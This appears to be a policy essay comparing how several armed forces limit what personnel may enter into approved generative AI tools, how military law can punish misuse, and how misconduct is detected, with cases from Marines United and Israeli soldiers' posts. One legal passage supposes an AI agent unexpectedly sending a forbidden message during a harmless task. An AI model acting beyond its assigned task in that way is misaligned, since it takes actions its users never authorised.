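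DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every American service except the Coast Guard had adopted GenAI.mil as its main platform. The Navy Department, which includes the Marine Corps, made it mandatory and gave commands until 30 April to move over, according to Oliverio. The Marine Corps' data rule changed within the year, although one main platform should mean one rule.

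Marines may open GenAI.mil only on government equipment and must log in with an identity card. They can then type a question or upload a PDF, Word or plain text file, and the platform saves the conversation for later. The hardware and login enforce most of the rules up to this point, but each Marine decides what belongs in the prompt and is accountable for any product made from the answer.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the whole force signed on 21 January, set the first data limit. It approved the platform for controlled unclassified information (CUI) but excluded classified information; personally identifiable information (PII), which is anything that identifies a particular person; and protected health information (PHI), a legal category of medical data.

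The U.S. Department of Defense teaches in its 2026 security training that CUI includes both PII and PHI. The January message therefore allowed CUI but barred two types of it. A Marine who knew only that the platform was "approved for CUI" could break the rule by uploading a document correctly marked CUI. The limit also excluded much of the paperwork people most wanted help with. A Marine could upload a logistics plan marked CUI, but not an award citation or a performance evaluation, because these name their subjects and a name is personal data.

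Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guidance page for Marines, lists 36 categories of personal information that the platform may now process under an authorisation the site received on 29 November. They include Social Security numbers, biometrics, information about children, religious preference, law enforcement information and "medical information". Protected health information (PHI) and classified information remain forbidden. The January message is still published with its old wording, so a Marine who looks up the official text will read that all personal data are off limits.

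### Could a corporal apply the rule?

Suppose a corporal in a company office has to write a memo explaining that a Marine missed a rifle qualification because of a sprained knee and is on light duty until Friday. Those details are medical information, which is on the permitted list, but they could also be protected health information (PHI), which is forbidden.

Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, whether information counts as protected health information (PHI) depends largely on who holds it. PHI is, roughly, health information about an identifiable person that a medical provider, a health insurer or one of their contractors holds. If a Marine tells a corporal about a knee problem over breakfast, that is probably not PHI. If the corporal reads the same words on a slip from the base clinic, the slip is a medical record, and it is unclear whether the corporal may retype even one sentence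 from it.

Semper Admin describes the banned data by subject as well as by source. It lists medical records and insurance claims, but also mental health information and "other healthcare data", which is broad enough to cover most of what people ordinarily mean by "medical information". It advises users to keep out medical records and healthcare data, and not to submit anything they are unsure about. This is sensible, but a cautious corporal who follows it will leave out data that is permitted, and a more confident one may still paste in a clinic slip and face administrative or disciplinary action.

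The corporal can therefore handle the clear cases, such as a home address (allowed) or a scanned psychiatric report (forbidden), but not the ones in between. A rule based on where the document came from, such as "nothing from a clinic, counsellor or health insurer", would be easier to apply. It would exclude some lawful uses and would not cover every secret a Marine shares in conversation. But the corporal could follow it without knowing health law, and a sergeant could check it by asking where the information came from.

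Approval of a platform also does not mean that everyone with access may enter all their unclassified material. In February 2026, bomb-disposal technicians were warned not to upload restricted data even to approved platforms. Accreditation covers whether the system protects data from outsiders, but not which insiders need to see a particular procedure. Details of how technicians disarm a device would be valuable to anyone who builds one. Such specialists therefore need their own rule in addition to the general one.

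Users can hardly be expected to judge the technology themselves. On 30 March, ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees classified information and CUI across the government, issued a notice prohibiting federal staff from entering either kind into AI systems that are internet-enabled, connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or linked to environments without the right accreditation. Read literally, the first condition might rule out GenAI.mil, which can search the web. But the notice also describes systems that take in outside information without passing on what users enter, and it describes them as better at protecting data. It leaves the decision to an agency's security and information officers. An approved list is useful here because these officers examine the connections once, and users then only need to know the name of the tool.

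### How other forces draw the line

The British policy relies mainly on controlling which tools staff use. For work, they may use only generative AI that the ministry provides or authorises, and they must not enter any ministry information into public AI tools or internet search engines. Because the ban covers all ministry information, users do not have to sort it into kinds. The policy also applies to contractors, and a breach may lead to disciplinary action or a criminal investigation. Without the ban on search engines, staff could still expose ministry information to AI through the summaries that search engines generate. But "MOD information" is very broad, and a soldier who looks up a published phone number for a barracks may technically be in breach. If people see colleagues breaking a rule harmlessly every day, they may take it less seriously when it matters.

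The Canadian Department of National Defence's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in the DND/CAF* (2025) is short enough to fit on a poster. It names Microsoft's Copilot as the approved tool, for unclassified data only. Staff may use it to draft reports, make charts, summarise, translate with expert review and get help with general queries. They may not use AI in place of legal or military advisers, or to verify intelligence or operational details. They also may not generate realistic images of military personnel or alter photographs of them, so a supervisor who finds such an image does not need to decide whether it is degrading.

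The poster is less clear about personal data. It forbids people to put personal, sensitive or protected information into "public tools", but doesn't specify what they may put into Copilot. In Canada, "protected" marks information that could harm a person or an organisation rather than the national interest. It is not strictly a classification, so a clerk could argue that a protected personnel letter counts as unclassified. The department has a fuller guideline on its internal network.

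*Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025), from the Canadian Department of National Defence, includes the transcript of a short film that accompanies the poster. In the film, a fictional Captain Smith pastes a draft briefing note on troop deployments into a public AI tool to fix the grammar, and weeks later a journalist publishes strangely similar details. Smith's motive is realistic, but the leak is less so, because a model does not usually learn one user's text and reproduce it for a stranger within weeks. Soldiers who know this may dismiss the film, even though its advice is right.

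New Zealand's rule is the easiest to apply. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) released its guidance for Copilot Chat in reply to a freedom-of-information request. Copilot Chat is the free version of Microsoft's assistant and the only AI tool approved for all of the force's personnel. They may enter information up to the RESTRICTED level, including documents marked MEDICAL or STAFF if those are within the limit. A corporal with a properly marked clinic letter can therefore tell from its markings whether it may be entered. Staff must also declare when they have used the tool for official documents and briefings, and they need prior approval to use any other AI tool.

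The released papers also show how much a force may rely on its supplier's assurances. The staff guidance describes the risks as "fully understood". The risk assessment from May 2025 rated them low to moderate, but its reviewers wrote that they had relied largely on Microsoft's public documents and that the force should test the controls on its own system. For web searches, Copilot sends out only keywords from the prompt. This protects the document, but a place name and a date may be enough to compromise operations security.

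France built its own platform, GenIAl.intradef, which the Ministère des Armées (2025) announced that February as a secure and sovereign tool for all its civilian and military staff. Bibliothèque des initiatives (2025), a government catalogue of public-service projects, describes it as opening gradually on the ministry's internal network, with a chatbot and tools for drafting, translation and summaries. Keeping the service in-house reduces the worry about what a foreign company might do with prompts, but the ministry still needs limits on what staff enter, because colleagues on the same network are not all entitled to see the same information.

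Australia has published principles for military AI but no rules on what data personnel may enter into generative AI tools. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which covers everything from weapons to office software, requires an identifiable official, the "Accountable Officer", to answer for each AI capability throughout its life and to ensure that users are suitably trained. This helps an investigator find the person who accepted a system's risks. Defence may set limits on data entry in its internal security instructions.

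| Force | Approved tool | What staff may enter | What the user has to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Marine Corps | GenAI.mil, plus some older government tools | CUI and 36 kinds of personal data | Whether health information counts as "protected" |
| UK | Any that the ministry provides or authorises | Whatever the tool's classification permits | Whether the tool is public |
| Canada | Copilot | Unclassified data | Whether "unclassified" includes protected data |
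| New Zealand | Copilot Chat | Data up to RESTRICTED | The marking on the document |

New Zealand's approach depends on correct markings, but a person who types a new paragraph from memory has no marking to read and must choose one. Markings on individual pieces of information also don't show whether combining them is dangerous. American officials may decide that several pieces of controlled unclassified information (CUI) are classified when combined, and a planner could combine them in a chat history without noticing. None of the four rules gives users a practical way to spot this.

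### What the approved tool changes

The approved tool does better on the transfer test than the limit on what data people may enter into it. The platform can record each prompt, and the login identifies the user. New Zealand, for example, tells its staff that Copilot Chat records their prompts. People can tell whether they are using the approved tool if its page is clearly labelled. An approved tool also works before any harm occurs, because it gives people less reason to use a private phone.

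The data limit works only if users recognise restricted information and choose not to enter it. A supervisor who later read the prompt might not recognise it either, as the case of the sprained knee suggests. A mistake on an approved platform does less harm than the same mistake on a public tool. Entering a medical record in GenAI.mil breaks the rules and violates someone's privacy, but the record stays on a system that the department can search and clean up.

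The weakest point is access. The Marine rule excludes personal devices, for good reasons, but many junior troops do not sit at a government computer all day. A lance corporal writing a counselling form in the barracks at night may have only a personal phone. The Romanian team broke the messaging rules when it lacked approved equipment, and the same can happen with AI if troops cannot reach the approved tool when they need it.

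### Whether approval makes people careless

Michael Aaron Cody, an independent analyst, argues that approved tools are themselves a danger. In Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026), Cody writes that "the risk is not ignorance, it is normalization". Once a chatbot becomes part of the daily routine, people stop thinking about what they give it, and temporary permissions become standard practice. Cody argues that certification makes this worse because it reassures leaders without changing what users do. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, which Cody published in September 2026, cites research in which people disclosed more to conversational software than to other people or to questionnaires, particularly when the software seemed anonymous and did not judge them. Cody adds that more users mean more accounts and stored projects for an enemy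 to attack, and that training cannot solve the problem.

The Marine Corps' experience partly fits this. In ten months, the Corps went from allowing no personal data to allowing 36 kinds. But nobody has shown that this made users careless, and Cody acknowledges that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach. The disclosure research is also only loosely relevant. People who confide in a chatbot because it feels anonymous are in a different position from a clerk who has logged in with an official identity card.

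Armed forces also have a good reason to let personnel enter more data into approved tools. When the Australian Attorney-General's Department, a civilian ministry, offered staff an AI tool that they could not use with their own data, most ignored it. iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM* quotes an official summarising their reaction as "I've got actual work to do, and I can't use my data". Staff began doing real work with AI once the department provided tools that could handle it. In a force ordered to use AI, personnel who face such a limit may take their work to a public chatbot instead of giving up.

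Cody's argument is strongest on habits that people carry from one tool to another. A clerk who pastes rosters into the military version of ChatGPT all day may do the same at home on the public version, which looks much like it, whereas WhatsApp and BwMessenger look like different products. A force can reduce this risk cheaply by giving the approved version its own name and colours and by listing the permitted types of data next to the box where people type. It can also allow new types of data one at a time, starting with those that clerks need most. The Marines' list, by contrast, does not distinguish Social Security numbers, religious preference or information about children from a work telephone number.

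## Rules that can be enforced by punishment

Limits on what people may enter into an AI tool work only if users follow them, and an armed force can punish those who do not. A commander can reprimand a soldier for almost any lapse, but a court-martial requires a binding rule and proof that the accused broke it. The main American rules on generative AI only partly meet these conditions. In 2017 the Marine Corps found that it could do little about online misconduct committed before it had a rule against it.

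### What turns advice into an offence

Article 92 is the article usually used to charge American service members with breaking a rule. Its three charges differ in the knowledge they require and the confinement they carry. The terms below come from the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the court-martial manual that defines offences.

| Charge under Article 92 | What the accused must have known | Longest confinement |
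|---|---|---|
| Violating a general order or regulation | Nothing, since ignorance is no defence | 2 years |
| Disobeying another lawful order | The order itself | 6 months |
| Dereliction of duty | The duty, or enough that the accused should have known of it | 3 months if negligent, 6 if wilful |

Only a few officials can issue a general order or regulation: the President, the Secretary of Defense, the service secretaries and, for their own commands, generals and admirals in command and other officers who can convene a general court-martial. The text must also be punitive. To decide whether it is, courts read the whole document and ask whether it governs the conduct of individuals and whether a reader can tell that a breach brings a penalty.

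*United States v. LeBlanc* (2015), decided by the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals, is a good example of the test. Craig LeBlanc, a training instructor, had sex with a trainee and tried to start a relationship with another, which a regulation forbade. The Air Force's drafting rules told authors to name the punishable parts in the opening paragraph, to use words such as "must" and "will not", and to warn of Article 92 beside each prohibition. LeBlanc argued that the regulation was unenforceable because it gave the warning only in the opening paragraph. Four of the six judges disagreed because they thought that warning was enough and that repeating it would bury the rule in legal jargon.

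Defense Department policy can fail the same test. In *United States v. Green*, a soldier pleaded guilty to possessing drug paraphernalia in violation of a department directive. The directive described the ban as department policy, but it set no sanctions and left officials to put the policy into effect, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Green*. The Army's appeals court held that it was a general policy and could not support the charge (Lexplug's *United States v. Green*). The U.S. Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. Blanchard* (1985) repeats an older principle that leads to the same result: an order is not a general order if subordinate commanders must implement it before it works as a code of conduct. This is a problem for AI policy, because headquarters tend to set principles and leave each command to work out the rest.

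Any order can be unenforceable if its wording is too vague. *Failure To Obey Order Or Regulation*, an Army training text, describes a case in which a superior ordered a soldier "to train". A court found this too unclear because it did not direct the soldier to do or stop doing any particular thing. An order to "use AI responsibly" would probably be too unclear for the same reason.

### Marines United

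In March 2017 Thomas Brennan, a journalist and Marine veteran, revealed that members of a private Facebook group called Marines United were sharing nude photographs of servicewomen. Stars and Stripes reported that the group had some 30,000 members, made up of serving and former Marines and Navy medical corpsmen; a later report put the number at 50,000. Members circulated a link to an online drive that held the pictures. Some comments were obscene or threatening, and the posts identified some of the women.

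Facebook shut the group before criminal investigators could act. This stopped the sharing there, but the Naval Criminal Investigative Service then had to reconstruct who had done what. By April 2017 it had reviewed some 75,000 images from more than 150 websites and found only 27 people who might have committed felonies. It referred another 29 people to the Marine Corps for commanders to deal with. Later that month, Marine Corps Times (2017) reported that more than 30 Marines had been referred to commanders and that officials would not say whether any had yet been disciplined.

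One reason for the low number was a gap in the law. Military law already punished secretly recording someone undressed and passing on such recordings. But PBS reported that investigators found the overwhelming majority of the Marines United photographs were selfies or posed. The women had agreed to the pictures and had often sent them to a partner, and no article specifically forbade that partner to share them with thousands of strangers. Prosecutors could still use Article 134, the general article on conduct that harms discipline or discredits the forces, but they had to prove that the sharing had that effect.

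Commanders punished insults much faster than image-sharing. The first two Marines to face discipline had written derogatory comments about someone in their chain of command on a successor page, United States Grunt Corps. Officials at their base, Camp Pendleton, learned of the comments on a Wednesday, and the two had accepted non-judicial punishment by that Friday, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Both were demoted. A battalion commander could read the public comments and judge them immediately, whereas it was hard to tell who had uploaded a stolen photograph to a shared drive.

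*11 Troops Kicked Out After Court-Martial in Wake of Marines United Scandal* (Seck, 2018) gives the fullest count of the results, as of September 2018. General Glenn Walters, the Marine Corps' second-in-command, said that it had identified 185 suspects, 22 of them civilians. Of the 101 cases it had completed, 11 had gone to court-martial, 16 had ended in non-judicial punishment, 8 in administrative discharge and 29 in other adverse administrative action. The other 37 ended without formal action. These figures include similar misconduct elsewhere on social media, so they overstate the totals for Marines United itself.

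Walters also said that all the courts-martial had led to bad-conduct discharges. That cannot be quite right, because two of the 11 were summary courts-martial, the lowest kind, which have no power to discharge anyone. Walters expected that even a lighter penalty, a formal counselling entry, would end the careers of most junior Marines who received one by keeping them from promotion.

Nobody knows how many members shared or even viewed the pictures, so it is hard to say what proportion of offenders the Corps caught. But the 185 suspects were well under one per cent of even the lower estimate of the group's size, and they had left a trail on websites that investigators could search. This suggests that punishment may do little to control private prompts, which are harder to trace.

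### The new regulation and the new article

The Navy Department closed the gap for its own people within about six weeks. On 18 April 2017 the acting Navy Secretary, Sean Stackley, added Article 1168 to Navy Regulations. It forbade sailors and Marines to distribute an intimate image if they knew or should have known that the person shown had not consented, and if they acted for gain, to humiliate, or with reckless disregard for the harm. Because a service secretary had issued it as a general regulation, violations could be punished under Article 92.

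Congress then extended the offence to all the services by adding Article 117a to the military code in December 2017. An Army lawyer called Marines United a driving force behind the change in *Prosecutors get new tools to attack malicious sexual posts* (Suits, 2018). The prosecution must prove that the accused knowingly and wrongfully distributed an intimate image of an identifiable adult who had not consented. It must also prove that the accused had reason to know that the person expected privacy and that sharing the image was likely to cause harm. The conduct must have a direct connection to a military mission or environment.

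Prosecutors could not use the article against the original offenders, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the act. In later cases, however, they no longer have to stretch other offences to fit. In 2022, for instance, the highest military court upheld a soldier's guilty plea under the article in *United States v. Hiser*, a case about intimate videos on a pornography site. Nobody has shown that the article reduced the sharing of images. Walters was more hopeful about reporting. By then, about eight per cent of reports were coming from male Marines who had seen another Marine do wrong, and the Corps had made it mandatory to report such misconduct. It had also introduced a class for recruits and a form on which they acknowledged the rules.

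### Does Article 117a cover AI-made images?

Article 117a of the U.S. Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes sharing intimate images without consent, probably doesn't cover AI-generated nudes as Congress wrote it in 2017. The article covers computer images "made by any means", which a prosecutor could argue includes the output of an image generator. But the accused must have had reason to know that the depicted person expected privacy when the image was made. If a soldier feeds a colleague's official portrait into a generator, the portrait wasn't made in private, and the naked body in the result isn't the colleague's. Legislators evidently saw the problem, since *H.R. 5090* (2025), a House bill by Representative Nancy Mace, would have added digital forgeries to the article.

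The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft of May 2026, proposes a full rewrite of the image-distribution offence. It would cover "digitally forged" images, defined as images of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from authentic ones. Privacy would matter in only one of the offence's three alternative versions, and that version covers only authentic images. The prosecution would no longer have to prove a military connection. The offence would not cover obvious fakes, humiliating pictures of fully dressed soldiers, or forgeries that their maker shows to no one.

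This was still a proposal in late 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still refers to the Senate's own bill, and the two chambers have to agree on one text before it can become law.

Prosecutors can also use the Take It Down Act of May 2025, because Article 134 lets a court-martial try most federal crimes. The Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, including realistic AI forgeries, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. The defence might argue that Congress meant Article 117a to be the only military offence for such images, because prosecutors may not use Article 134, the general article, to fill gaps in a specific one. A service secretary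 could avoid the argument by issuing a regulation that explicitly covers forged images, as Stackley did for real ones.

Two existing articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice already cover some cases involving fake nudes, however the pictures were made. Anyone who threatens to post a fake nude of a colleague unless the colleague does something may be guilty under Article 115, which covers threats to injure a person's reputation. A sergeant who circulates a fake nude of a subordinate may be guilty of maltreatment under Article 93, which includes deliberate or repeated offensive comments or gestures of a sexual nature.

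### What the Army and Marine Corps rules can support

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, a memorandum that Chief Information Officer Leonel Garciga signed on 27 June 2024, gives users "sole responsibility" for what they enter and for accepting the output. They are not responsible for a tool's raw output, but they are responsible for any product or decision they make with it. They "should distrust and verify all outputs" and "should label" any document made wholly or partly with AI, but may decide whether to add a citation. Commands are discouraged from banning the tools and should weigh benefits against risks.

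The memo would almost certainly fail as a general regulation. Garciga was neither a service secretary nor a commander, and the memo carries no warning of Article 92. Most of its instructions to users begin with "should". One sentence deals with misuse, which "should be treated in accordance with existing policy", but the two references beside it lead to a federal framework for managing AI risk and a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI. These are unlikely to contain the list of offences or penalties that a prosecutor would need.

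The memo's phrase "sole responsibility" establishes who is accountable when somebody breaks another rule, such as the department's rule for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), but it forbids nothing itself. A colonel who ignores the advice against bans and forbids a tool commits no offence, and the colonel's soldiers must still obey the ban if it is otherwise lawful.

U.S. Marine Corps message 018/26, of January 2026, has the same weakness where it makes the user "accountable for any products derived from the system", because a Marine cannot violate a statement about accountability. The data limit is nearly as weak, because the message describes GenAI.mil as "not approved" for personal data without ordering Marines to keep such data out. The only clear "must" applies to commands that want to buy or build their own AI tool. A defence lawyer could also dispute whether the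 message was an order from a general "in command", because the lieutenant general who released it did so as head of a headquarters department.

The instruction to check output is more useful to a prosecutor. The message makes all personnel responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying" output before official use, which gives Marines the duty that a dereliction charge requires. The Army's "should" is weaker, but it could still help show what a careful soldier would have done. Either way, the prosecution must prove that the accused took less care than a reasonably prudent person would have, and the usual maximum for neglect is three months' confinement.

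These texts can support a modest charge for carelessness, but by themselves they don't make it a serious offence to put the wrong data in the wrong tool. Any commanding general could make it one within their command by issuing a one-page order.

### Matching the misuse to an offence

Existing law covers much AI misuse without mentioning AI. The British entries below refer to sections of the Armed Forces Act 2006.

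| Misuse | US charges | British charges | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing protected information | Article 92 | Section 13, contravening standing orders | That a binding rule covered the data. In Britain, also that the accused knew of the order or could reasonably be expected to |
| Revealing a location or plan | Article 92 | Section 17, disclosing information useful to an enemy; section 13 | For section 17, that the accused had reason to believe an enemy could use it. Otherwise, that an order forbade disclosing the detail |
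| Degrading colleagues or faking images | Article 117a for real intimate images; Article 134 with the Take It Down Act for forged ones; Articles 93 and 115 | Section 42, which applies ordinary criminal law; section 22, ill-treating subordinates | That the accused shared the image without consent. US charges also require harm, likely harm or a threat, or that the victim was a subordinate |
| Passing off unchecked output | Article 92, dereliction; Article 107, false official statement | Section 15, performing a duty negligently; section 18, false records | A duty to check and a failure of ordinary care. For Article 107 and section 18, that the accused knew the statement was false |
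| Letting software act without authority | Article 92; Article 123 on government computers | Sections 13 and 15; section 19, conduct prejudicial to good order | An order that limited the software, or a duty to supervise it. For Article 123, usually an unauthorised purpose |

British law is ahead on faked images. Since January 2024, English criminal law has covered the sharing of intimate pictures that only "appear to show" a person, and section 42 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes this a service offence. Parliament has since legislated against creating such images.

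The table is weakest on unchecked output. The law firm Tully Rinckey's *Generative AI at the DoW* warns troops that there is no "AI defense" and that they are responsible for false official statements in an AI-written document. This is right about dereliction, but it goes too far if it refers to Article 107, which requires knowledge that the statement was false and an intent to deceive. A lieutenant who signs a readiness report without noticing that the chatbot invented a figure has been careless but has not lied. Using the tool may even help the defence, since an invented figure is easy to miss in a fluent report.

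Article 134 may allow charges for misconduct that the specific articles leave out. The Department of Defense's *UCMJ Article 134 General Article*, from an older edition of the manual, defines discrediting the forces as injuring their reputation. A public scandal over faked images might meet that definition, but a private prompt that nobody outside the unit hears about would be unlikely to, and the prosecution would have to prove harm to discipline instead.

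Under Article 77, people commit an offence themselves if they knowingly or intentionally set in motion an "inanimate agency" that carries it out. A captain who tells an AI agent to send a forbidden message is therefore as guilty as one who sends it personally. But if the agent unexpectedly sends the message while doing a harmless task, the captain did not intend it, and dereliction may be the only charge available.

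### A sergeant's evaluations

In a hypothetical case, an Army sergeant has evaluations of five soldiers due on Monday. On Sunday night, the sergeant uses a private laptop to paste the soldiers' names, fitness scores and disciplinary notes into a public chatbot, and adds that one soldier has been missing work because of a divorce. The chatbot returns five good drafts.

The sergeant has almost certainly broken a rule. *Large Language Models*, an article by the Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda, explains that personnel records are a common type of CUI, which staff may handle only on Defense Department systems or approved contractor systems. Leaving out the names would not have helped much because, as DeLaCerda points out, the line between protected and unprotected details is blurred.

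To charge the sergeant with violating a general regulation, the prosecution would have to show that the department's CUI instruction, or an Army regulation on privacy, is punitive, because breaking a rule is not in itself an offence. *Green* suggests that a policy document may not be punitive. If the instruction or regulation is, the two-year maximum applies.

A local order would make the case simpler. Suppose the battalion commander had written: "Soldiers will not enter information about another person into any AI tool except GenAI.mil." The order prohibits a specific act, which the sergeant either did or did not do. The prosecution would have to prove that the sergeant actually knew of the order, for example with a signed briefing sheet. The maximum confinement is six months, which makes this a "minor" offence by the usual measure, so the company commander could handle it with non-judicial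 punishment.

Without such an order, the prosecution could still charge dereliction of duty. It could use annual security training to show that the sergeant should have known of the duty to protect the data. Neglect would be easy to argue because the approved tool existed, unless the sergeant could not access it on a Sunday night.

The sergeant can be punished only if somebody finds out, which is unlikely with a private laptop, and the sergeant has a right not to answer questions. If the sergeant had tried this at work and the network had blocked the upload, there would be a log, and the attempt itself could be an offence under Article 80. The prosecution would have to prove that the sergeant intended to do what the regulation forbids, but not that the sergeant intended to break the regulation.

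A sensible commander would probably counsel the sergeant, have the chat deleted, tell the five soldiers, and issue the missing order. A reprimand would be fair if the sergeant had ignored a clear warning. A court-martial would be hard to justify unless the data had reached someone who used it. A Marine sergeant who put most of the same details into GenAI.mil after its data rules changed in late November would have done nothing wrong.

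### Honest mistakes and hidden use

Vague rules can teach people to hide what they do. They are less likely than it might seem to get people who meant no harm convicted at court-martial, because courts reject orders that are too vague. Ineptitude is also not dereliction. The manual's example is a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify, and a clerk who checks an AI summary honestly but lacks the knowledge to spot the error is in much the same position. The greater risk in court comes from clear general regulations, because a soldier who never heard of the rule has no defence. Drafters should therefore limit such regulations to acts that anyone would recognise as wrong.

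Vague rules do more harm in cases that never reach trial. A commander can write a reprimand or a poor evaluation without identifying a precise offence, and no judge reviews the rule's wording. Non-judicial punishment does require an offence, but soldiers often accept it rather than face a trial, which would test whether there was one. GAO, the congressional audit office, notes that a record of non-judicial punishment can stigmatise a career and lead to an involuntary discharge on less than honourable terms.

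The second half of the objection, that punishment drives misuse into hiding, has some support from Marines United, whose successor page appeared after Facebook closed the group. AI users can hide more easily than members of such a group, because they need no audience. A soldier who realises a day later that a prompt contained a convoy's departure time is the only person who can warn the unit, and a punitive rule gives that soldier a strong reason to keep quiet. If the soldier does, the unit loses its chance to change the time.

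In American civil aviation, pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided that the violation involved no crime or accident. An AI rule could similarly exempt users who accidentally enter prohibited information and report it within a day, while still punishing people who act deliberately or conceal a breach. The exemption would deter few careless users, but it would bring in reports that investigators could not otherwise get. The general who signs the order has to include the exemption, because a captain ordinarily has no power to promise a soldier immunity from court-martial.

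## Monitoring, records and investigation

Promising not to punish people who own up quickly will bring some breaches to light, but the force has to find the others. Sometimes an outsider comes across a public post, or a comrade tips off an investigator. Security software can raise an alert when somebody sends a document to an outside site, as it reportedly did when the acting head of the US civilian cyber agency uploaded files to ChatGPT. Investigators can also search logs, which record who did what on a system and when.

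Military phone scandals have mostly come to light through posts and tip-offs, because people who film or share something usually want others to see it. Discovery can still be slow. It took a journalist to expose Marines United, and the American airman Jack Teixeira shared classified documents in an online chat group for months before the authorities noticed.

### Israeli soldiers' videos from Gaza

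During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli soldiers posted thousands of photographs and videos of themselves. Some showed them eating or greeting their families, while others showed them vandalising shops, mocking Palestinians or posing with bound and blindfolded detainees. Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rules already forbade much of this. Soldiers were not supposed to use personal phones on operational duty, and the army's chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, told them that filming outside the operational mission was forbidden, as Czerny (2024) reported in *IDF Soldiers' Gaza Footage Sparks Genocide Charges at ICC for 1,000 Troops*. Regulations also restrict posts that may affect the army's image, according to a New York Times review reprinted in Jordan News' *What IOF videos reveal*.

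Outsiders found the posts easily. Bellingcat's *Social Media Posts Show Off Blindfolded and Bound Palestinian Detainees* (2024) used simple Hebrew search terms, including the words for "Gaza" and "Khan Younis". In February 2024 the BBC analysed hundreds of videos and identified eight that showed detainees, all posted by serving or former soldiers who did not hide their identities. The army ended one reservist's service and promised "significant command measures" against the soldiers involved. Later that month its top lawyer, Military Advocate General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, warned commanders about looting and the mistreatment of detainees.

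Capital FM's *Israel troops continue posting abuse footage despite pledge to act* reports that the BBC then examined another 45 photographs and videos. Eleven soldiers from one brigade had posted them, again without hiding their identity, and the army did not respond when the BBC asked whether it had disciplined them, according to Arab News. Al Jazeera's investigators compiled the largest collection, a database of more than 2,500 soldiers' accounts.

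The number of soldiers punished is harder to establish. The Israeli rights group Yesh Din obtained the army's figures through freedom-of-information requests, and Drop Site News published them in *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*. Up to March 2025, the army had filed three indictments for offences against Palestinians related to the war. One was for looting, against a reservist who had taken cash from a house in Rafah. The case began at a bank, when he tried to deposit the money in his own account and some of the notes turned out to be counterfeit. He received 60 days in prison, while other soldiers who had filmed themselves looting or vandalising property faced no action, according to Haaretz data cited in TRT World's *Videos abound, but only one Israeli soldier charged with Gaza looting* (2026).

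Comparing three indictments with 2,500 accounts overstates the gap. Many of the posts are crass but not criminal, and indictments do not include punishments imposed by commanders. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israeli military investigations into deaths in Gaza* mentions soldiers who took household appliances and faced disciplinary rather than criminal proceedings. A fair comparison would need the number of disciplinary cases and military police investigations the army opened over forbidden posts between 2023 and 2025, which the Israeli legislator Gilad Kariv requested from the defence minister in January 2026.

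The cases that ended in punishment often followed publicity, so a soldier's chance of being punished depended partly on how much attention his post attracted. A soldier from the Golani Brigade received 20 days in military prison after he posted a video of himself firing bursts towards Gaza. By then, a pro-Palestinian account that monitors soldiers' posts had spread the video to millions of viewers, as All Israel News reported in *Israel jails IDF soldier over firing bursts toward Gaza*.

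### Too many photographs to check

The army had an information security department of about 1,400 soldiers for this work. Israel Hayom's *IDF's digital security nightmare* (2025) reports that the department's task covered over 1.5 million photographs a day from about 350,000 soldiers. The newspaper concluded that the army had no real way to enforce its policy on private accounts and relied mainly on soldiers' sense of responsibility.

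The army's own units also leaked information. The Nahal Brigade's Instagram account gave the time and place of a ceremony that hundreds of fighters would attend to mark its departure from Gaza. A division's film team posted a map with the code names of places where it had operated. The information security department replied that commanders and security officers supervised these pages and that most of the content followed the guidelines. In July 2026 the army suspended all accounts run by units below division level, according to Israel National News' *IDF orders shutdown of most military social media accounts* (2026). A headquarters can supervise a few dozen pages far more easily than hundreds, and it can close official pages without having to detect anything first.

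The soldiers' posts had consequences outside Israel. In October 2024 a Belgian organisation sent the International Criminal Court the names of about 1,000 soldiers, based mainly on material they had posted. *The Digital Offensive on IDF Soldiers* (Czerny, 2025) describes an archive of more than 350 gigabytes that activists later assembled to preserve posts even if soldiers deleted them. An Israeli insurer set up a million-dollar fund to fly customers home if they faced arrest abroad, and paid for two soldiers to leave Amsterdam.

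Nobody had been prosecuted by August 2026, despite dozens of complaints from one of the main groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hind Rajab Foundation targets IDF soldiers worldwide with no prosecutions*. In November the group filed another complaint, in Spain, against two visiting soldiers. So far the exposure has led to cancelled holidays and anxiety for soldiers but no convictions. The archive will remain available for as long as anyone wants to use it.

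### Software that scans soldiers' posts

In November 2025, Israeli media reported that the army had built an AI system, Morpheus, to scan soldiers' public social media posts. Ynet's *IDF deploys new AI system to track soldiers’ social media leaks* gives the fullest description. The system analyses text, images and video as soldiers upload them, and alerts an information security officer when a post seems to show a base, a classified location or sensitive equipment. The officer reviews the case and can tell the soldier to delete the post. The system is later meant to send warnings directly to soldiers' phones.

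A pilot program covered about 45,000 soldiers and flagged thousands of cases. The army planned to extend it to about 170,000 active-duty soldiers with public accounts, but military lawyers had not yet finished approving it. The army did not disclose how many flags were false, so the number of flags does not show how accurate the system is.

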